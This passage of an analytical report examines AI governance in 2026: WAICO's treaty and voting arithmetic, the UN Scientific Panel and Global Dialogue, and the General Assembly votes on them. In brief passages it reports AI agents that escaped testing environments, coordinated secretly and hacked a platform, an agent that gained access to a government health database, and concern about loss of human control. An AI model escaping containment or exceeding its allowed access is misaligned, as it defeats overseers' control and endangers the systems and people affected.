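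WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and take contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and the money must not distort the organisation's purposes. The Council also judges whether it would, so the safeguard is only as strict as its members want. The UN's two AI bodies can also take money from companies, but their donors must agree to publicity.

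Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council approves applications and could presumably refuse one. A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

### How many votes a decision takes

Under Article 7, the Council can take decisions only if two thirds of all members attend. It is supposed to act by consensus, but if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

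With 29 members, two thirds is 19.33, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but that is only 65%. With three members, the quorum is two, and both must vote in favour, because two thirds of two is 1.33. Magliveras warns that a single vote could carry a decision, but the proposal would fail if the other member voted against it.

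| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Both of his numbers could be right if abstentions don't count as votes, and WAICO may follow the Assembly in not counting them. If one of the 20 abstained, 13 votes out of 19 would be enough, and in a meeting of two, one vote would be enough if the other member abstained. But a government willing to abstain would often have let the proposal through by consensus anyway.

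Magliveras's broader worry is sound. The first three members could adopt the financial regulations and rules of procedure before anyone else had a vote, and later members would need a two-thirds majority to change them. He thinks WAICO's future would be in doubt if few others joined.

China has no veto under this rule. With three members, the other two could outvote it, and with 29, it would need nine allies to block a proposal if all voted. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the technology.

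### WAICO beside the UN's two AI bodies

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". The Panel and the Dialogue, by contrast, are parts of the UN.

| | WAICO | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Its own, once the treaty is in force | Acts through the UN | Acts through the UN |
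| Budget | Members' dues, project income and approved contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
| Membership | States that join the treaty | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | No fixed members; open to governments and other groups |
| Duration | Until its members end it | No expiry date; the Assembly may reconsider it from September 2027 | No expiry date; the Assembly may reconsider it from September 2027 |
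| Power over states | Can charge its members dues | None | None |

Separate legal personality means that WAICO will be able to own property and sign contracts in its own name, and that no UN vote can abolish it. But states outside WAICO may not have to recognise that personality. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that even non-members had to recognise the UN's legal personality, because 50 states representing the great majority of the world's countries had founded it. WAICO, with three members, could hardly rely on that reasoning.

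WAICO should also have a steadier income than the two UN bodies. The trade-off is a smaller membership and, as with UNIDO, the risk that governments leave because they dislike paying.

### A treaty without regulatory power

Joining WAICO will commit a government to little beyond its dues. The same was true of the IAEA at first, but its Statute already provided for some inspections. None of the WAICO provisions that Magliveras describes lets the organisation inspect a company, test a model or penalise a member.

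A treaty organisation has only the powers that its members write into the treaty or agree on later. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an article on the German international law site Völkerrechtsblog, illustrates this with three older agencies, all founded by treaty, whose powers over members differ widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and requires states to notify it when they depart from them. The expert groups of the International Telecommunication Union issue recommendations that governments often copy into national rules but are free to ignore.

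The same article, published eight days after the signing, proposes a much stronger WAICO that would set binding standards for high-risk AI, monitor compliance, settle disputes and run a facility to evaluate the most advanced models. Members could add such powers later, and the article recommends doing so through a framework convention with protocols. The powers would still not apply in the United States, which has not signed.

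Magliveras is more hopeful about the existing text and suggests that WAICO could adopt "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a further treaty. This is doubtful because, although Article 7 lets the Council take decisions, he cites no article that obliges members to apply them to AI in their own countries. Without such an article, a Council guideline on testing would have much the same force as an Assembly recommendation, and fewer governments would have agreed to it.

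WAICO could still affect how countries use AI. SESEC points out that most of the signatories have limited technical capacity, and raises the possibility that they will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. If WAICO trains a country's engineers on Chinese open-source models and helps its ministries write compatible rules, the country would be following China's standards without any legal duty to do so, and replacing those systems later would be expensive.

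### Support for the UN, or competition with it

China presents WAICO as supporting the UN. Article 3 refers to the UN process, and one of the organisation's three declared priorities is to support the UN, including by implementing the Global Digital Compact. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, which lent the organisation political approval but could not make it part of the UN.

Others describe WAICO in more ambitious terms. Xu (2025), a commentator for CGTN, welcomed the proposal as a pivotal step in reimagining the international order for technology. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* called the organisation a counterweight to Western rule-making. SESEC sees it as an "alternative governance architecture". Magliveras, who is critical of the UN's record on AI, thinks that newcomers such as WAICO will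 try to usurp a role the UN should have filled. He also cites a Carnegie Endowment study suggesting that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions.

These views can be reconciled, because a group of governments can support the UN process and also try to steer it. If WAICO's 38 members agreed on positions in Shanghai and then defended them together in New York, they would be working through the UN, where they would make up about a fifth of the Assembly. WAICO competes more directly with particular UN activities. Its work on aligning national rules overlaps with the Dialogue, whose agenda includes the compatibility of those rules, and its training programmes overlap with those of several UN agencies. WAICO has no counterpart to the Panel, though the Council could create one.

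Magliveras asks how the Dialogue could leave out an organisation that had produced its own rules, and how the Panel could ignore that organisation's work if the Panel had to draft a legal instrument on AI. The first question is fair, because the Dialogue is open to many kinds of participant. The second would arise only if the Assembly changed the Panel's mandate, because resolution 79/325 does not task the Panel with drafting legal instruments and requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive".

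WAICO could become a specialised agency only with the Assembly's approval. The Assembly could also pass a simpler resolution encouraging the UN to cooperate with WAICO. It adopted a resolution of this kind on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, at the meeting where it created the Panel and the Dialogue. The United States cast the only vote against that resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

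## The first year of the UN's AI bodies and the votes over their role, February to December 2026

The UN's two AI bodies began work while WAICO's treaty had not yet taken effect. The Panel got its 40 members in February 2026 and released its first report in July, just before the Dialogue first met. No government had asked for a vote when the Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025. In 2026 governments voted twice, once on who should sit on the Panel and once on a Russian text about the work of both bodies.

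### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint the 40 people Secretary-General Guterres had recommended for the Panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Earlier that day, the Assembly had appointed two members of the Joint Inspection Unit, one of them an American, without a vote.

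The American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Neither body can regulate anything. The American concern therefore makes more sense as a prediction that study and discussion will lead to regulation later, as the climate panel's first assessment helped lead to a treaty. That could happen with AI, but a treaty would bind only the governments that joined it.

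Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. He said the expert managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name and still vote for the other 39.

Most of the other speakers welcomed the appointments. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, asked the members to protect the Panel's independence. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked them to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. Oweke had criticised resolution 79/325 for leaving out all of these procedures.

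### Whether opposition affects the Panel's legal standing

A member state's opposition does not affect the Panel's legal standing. Resolution 79/325 created the Panel, and the February vote only filled its seats. If the Assembly had rejected the list, the Panel would have remained an organ without members until the Secretary-General proposed other names. Of the 119 votes cast, 117 were in favour, so the appointments would have passed even under the two-thirds rule for important questions.

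The United States makes a legal argument that the UN exceeded its competence. The argument would probably fail even if the Assembly agreed to refer it to the International Court of Justice, because studying and discussing a technology is well within the Assembly's functions.

The Panel needs no access or permission from the US government, so American hostility is more likely to reduce its influence than to stop its work. According to the Panel's report, 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters is in the United States, so the government with the most power to act on the findings voted against appointing the Panel's members.

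The General Assembly founded the Panel by vote, so the Panel does not depend on Guterres or on his successor, who takes office in January 2027. News reports are sometimes unclear about this. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described Guterres as having "established" the Panel, but the body he created by himself was the temporary advisory body of 2023.

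### The Panel's first report

The Assembly held an informal meeting on 19 June for a briefing on the Panel (United Nations, 2026, transcript). On 1 July the Panel released a preliminary report that its members had written in about a month and a half. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report to reporters at a briefing by the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*).

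Ressa summed up the report in three findings. AI is improving at an accelerating pace, a handful of companies and countries make the most important decisions about it, and nobody can promise that the most advanced systems will follow instructions. Bengio added that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". He also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but often get it after the technology has advanced.

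A yearly report will struggle to keep up with changes as large as those in the Panel's own report. In one example, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel's figures ran only to May, and Ressa told reporters that in this field May already felt like a while ago.

All 40 members had to agree on the report's text. According to Ressa, this pushed them away from the most alarming claims, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Broad agreement makes the report harder for a government to dismiss, but it also means that the report would probably understate a danger that half the members took very seriously and the other half doubted.

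An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would make its work "very politicized". Ressa said the prescribing would happen the following week in Geneva, when the Panel handed its report to the Dialogue.

But the Dialogue cannot prescribe anything either. It produces a summary by two co-chairs, which no government has to adopt. The Panel may describe the case for testing models before release, and the Dialogue may discuss it. But a government that wants an international body to do the testing will have to propose one itself, in the Assembly or in treaty talks.

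The Panel has also used its power to publish thematic briefs between annual reports. Its September brief on AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, described an incident from July. According to the Center on International Cooperation, agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Panel published its account within about two months, much faster than an annual report but too late to warn anyone about the incident. In July Ressa said that the members had also discussed a brief on children.

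### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent 248 days preparing it. They grouped the seven subjects listed in resolution 79/325 into four themes and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The Dialogue also had 24 side events.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. More than 20 UN members were therefore absent, but the group was still much wider than at any earlier forum on governing AI.

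At the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an AFP reporter asked whether the meeting would produce anything concrete. López named the AI Partnerships Hub, where governments and other groups can list projects they are already running and look for partners, and the co-chairs' summary, which would draw on the speeches and written submissions. She said that governments would use the summary, together with the Panel's report, as the basis for the second Dialogue and for the "common understandings" they are supposed to reach in 2027.

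This makes the summary more influential than its formal status suggests, because the points it includes will be easier to raise in 2027 than those it leaves out. By November, governments were already arguing over how to quote it.

Guterres had told the meeting that he would soon send the Assembly his recommendation for a global fund on AI. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, told reporters that the fund would not be ready by September but that she expected governments to set it up before the second Dialogue. She could not say how large it would be.

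### Whether dialogue is a form of governance

The Dialogue does not govern in the sense of making and enforcing rules. *Dialogue as Governance*, by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, uses "governance" more loosely. It describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare and contest their approaches to regulating AI and, where appropriate, make them work together. It also describes the Dialogue as connecting narrower forums, such as the G7 and the OECD, without replacing them.

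For this to work, they argue, governments need a minimum shared understanding of the problem. They looked for one in the statements from Geneva and found none on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan.

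Tammsaar, by contrast, had called human rights the "foundation for all of it" on the first day, and said this was a very strong message from the co-chairs' consultations around the world. Both accounts may be accurate, because the co-chairs had also consulted companies, researchers and civil society groups, while the scholars were reading mainly what governments said. However, only governments will negotiate the common understandings.

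The scholars also found little in the statements about which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They thought commitments were most likely on access to AI technology, together with help for governments in setting the conditions of that access. This fits the Assembly's record, since both AI resolutions of 2024 were largely about development. A focus on access would leave the risks that most worry the Panel's co-chairs to other institutions.

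The EJIL: Talk! scholars and the US government both think that talking about rules can eventually shape them, but the scholars welcome this and the US objects to it. Chatham House, which called the two UN bodies "mostly powerless", would presumably doubt that it happens often. One meeting is too little evidence to settle the question. A fair test would be whether any government changes a law, or accepts another country's safety tests as equivalent to its own, because of something it agreed to at the Dialogue.

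Baerbock told reporters that governments need not wait for all 193 members to agree. She gave the example of an app that could alter photographs of women and girls to make them appear undressed. She said that India had refused to let it operate in that form and that the company had disabled the feature very quickly. India could do this because it controls access to a large market, and the Dialogue has no comparable way to pressure a company.

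### Staff and money

According to the United Nations, a Joint Secretariat staffed by existing UN offices runs the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 provided no new money for either body, so both depend on the UN's general finances and on donors.

The UN's finances are poor. When Guterres introduced the Panel's report, he first complained that members do not always pay their UN dues in full or on time. Under the old rules, the UN also had to return unspent money to members, even when it was unspent only because members had never paid it. On 30 June the Assembly agreed to a trial in which the UN returns such funds only if it has the cash. This should help the Panel and the Dialogue indirectly, because "existing resources" are of little use to them if the offices concerned are short of cash.

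Attendance also depends on money. In November, Zambia pointed out that nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Without funding, a government with an equal right to speak in New York may be unable to send an official who understands the subject.

### The debates of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022. Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

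On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database.

France justified bringing the subject to the Security Council by arguing that advanced AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including for people who want to use it as a weapon. If the Council accepts that frontier AI can threaten international peace, it has powers that the General Assembly lacks, because UN members have promised to carry out the Council's decisions. It could in principle order states to control the most dangerous systems, but the United States and China can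 each veto such an order.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the warning against a drift "toward global governance" at the meeting, and he applied it to discussions in other forums as well as in the Council. China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. China wants more international cooperation on AI but has put much of its effort into WAICO. Its clearest request to the Panel, in February, was for more work on building countries' skills and resources.

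### The separate resolutions on military AI

Neither UN body may address military AI. The General Assembly deals with it through its First Committee, which handles disarmament and where votes are normal. In 2025 that committee put 49 of its 63 texts to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations.

In 2024 the committee approved a text on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The text encouraged states to address risks such as an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups.

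A year later the United States, which had supported a similar text, opposed the resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare quotes the American explanation that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The American position on military AI changed three months before the vote on the Panel, for much the same reason. The United States also opposed a second text, on the dangers of integrating AI into nuclear command systems.

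These resolutions are also mostly advice to states, but they can contain internal decisions. When the Netherlands introduced its draft in 2025, it said the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 (United Nations transcript). As with the Dialogue, the Assembly could vote to hold the meeting but could not decide what governments would do afterwards.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

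In November Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes all UN members, to approve a resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release.

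*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42 abstentions, as do other Russian outlets. The UN's figure is the better one to use, and the difference does not affect the result. The press release is dated 25 November, but Sputnik published the result late in the evening of 24 November, New York time, so the vote must have taken place by then.

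Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which has 13 paragraphs, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Its stated purpose was to review the two bodies' first yearly cycle of work and confirm that governments supported them. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and calls for capacity-building, technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity and stronger "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own digital systems. It also warns against letting a small group of companies and states monopolise AI, the online newspaper Vek reports.

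Russia's UN mission said this was the first text to combine these points with the support of most states that want to develop their own digital capacity. Many of the points were not new, since the Assembly had dealt with capacity-building, digital divides and technology transfer in both of its 2024 AI resolutions. The statement that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout an AI system's life cycle and the exclusion of military uses also follow earlier wording.

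According to published accounts, the draft gives neither body new powers, new staff or a budget. The Panel and the Dialogue will keep their current legal standing whether the Assembly adopts or rejects it.

Governments disagreed over the draft mainly because of the negotiations due in 2027. On behalf of the European Union, Ireland objected that Russia's text did not keep to a previous commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Ireland was probably referring to the review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed the lack of consensus.

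The United States also objected to the draft's content, saying that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Open-source AI was probably one of them, because critics had complained during the negotiations that the text gave it too much attention. These critics had also accused Russia of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue and of starting a parallel negotiation.

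Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, answered these complaints before the vote. He said Russia had removed the most problematic passages and accepted proposals from different regional groups, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. He denied that the draft would duplicate other processes. After the vote, he said Russia had not meant to split the consensus on AI, but accused Western governments of using procedural excuses to avoid decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries.

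Chumakov's accusation does not explain the 47 abstentions, though it may be right about some governments. Zambia, a developing country, abstained because the second Dialogue lacked funds. Mexico voted in favour but raised a concern close to the European one, asking governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Cuba gave the clearest support among the reported speeches, saying that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and writing its rules.

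The European objection has some merit, because a resolution that selects points from the first Dialogue's summary, six months before the second Dialogue, could give those points an advantage in the talks on common understandings. But the Assembly may legally comment on its own bodies at any time, and no rule requires Russia to wait for the co-chairs.

Recorded votes were usual in that round. The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, including one on sand and dust storms that passed by 179 votes to 3. The AI draft stood out for the number of governments that opposed it. A text on international trade, a subject on which governments often disagree, also drew 47 abstentions but only three votes against.

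The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland all opposed the Russian draft in November but had welcomed the Panel in February, so the 57 votes against the draft were not a rejection of the Panel or the Dialogue. The United States and Paraguay voted no both times. Russia's position had also changed. In September 2024 it tried to amend the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is attached, but two years later it sponsored a resolution supporting the bodies that the Compact had promised.

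The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December 2026, but no report of the vote had appeared by 5 December. The same 79 votes would be enough to adopt it, because the draft needs only a simple majority. Opponents could ask the Assembly to treat it as an important question, which would raise the requirement to 91 of the 136 votes cast, but they would first need a majority to approve that request. Russia's proposal for a cybercrime treaty started with similar support in 2019, 79 votes to 60, but that resolution set up a committee to write a treaty, whereas the AI draft does not start treaty negotiations.

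### The decisions due in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, with two new co-chairs who will lead the consultations on common understandings. López said the work between the two meetings would depend on the co-chairs.

The split in November makes a short or vague text more likely. The 79 governments that backed the Russian draft and the 57 that opposed it agree on much of what the Assembly said in 2024, including help for poorer countries and some respect for human rights. The co-chairs could use that language to write a short text acceptable to both groups. The two groups would find it much harder to agree on who should test advanced models, or on what a government should do after a serious AI incident.

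The Assembly will then review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. It can continue, change or end the two bodies' terms.

| Choice at the review | What it would take | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the terms alone | No decision | On the natural reading of resolution 79/325, both bodies carry on |
| Change the tasks or procedures | A simple majority, or no objection | For example, the Panel could have to watch for loss of human control every year |
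| Give the bodies their own money from the UN budget | Two thirds of the votes cast | Less dependence on donors and on staff from other offices |
| End one or both | A simple majority | The Panel's members would lose their seats before their terms ended |

The United States would find it hard to close the Panel by vote, because only Paraguay voted with it in February. It could more easily block a budget increase, because opponents of new spending need just over a third of the votes cast. Some governments that like the Panel may refuse to pay more for it while the UN is short of cash.

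If governments leave the terms as they are, the Assembly must next make a decision about the Panel by 11 February 2029, when all 40 members' terms end. The Panel will then have no one to write its reports unless the Secretary-General recommends new members and the Assembly appoints them.
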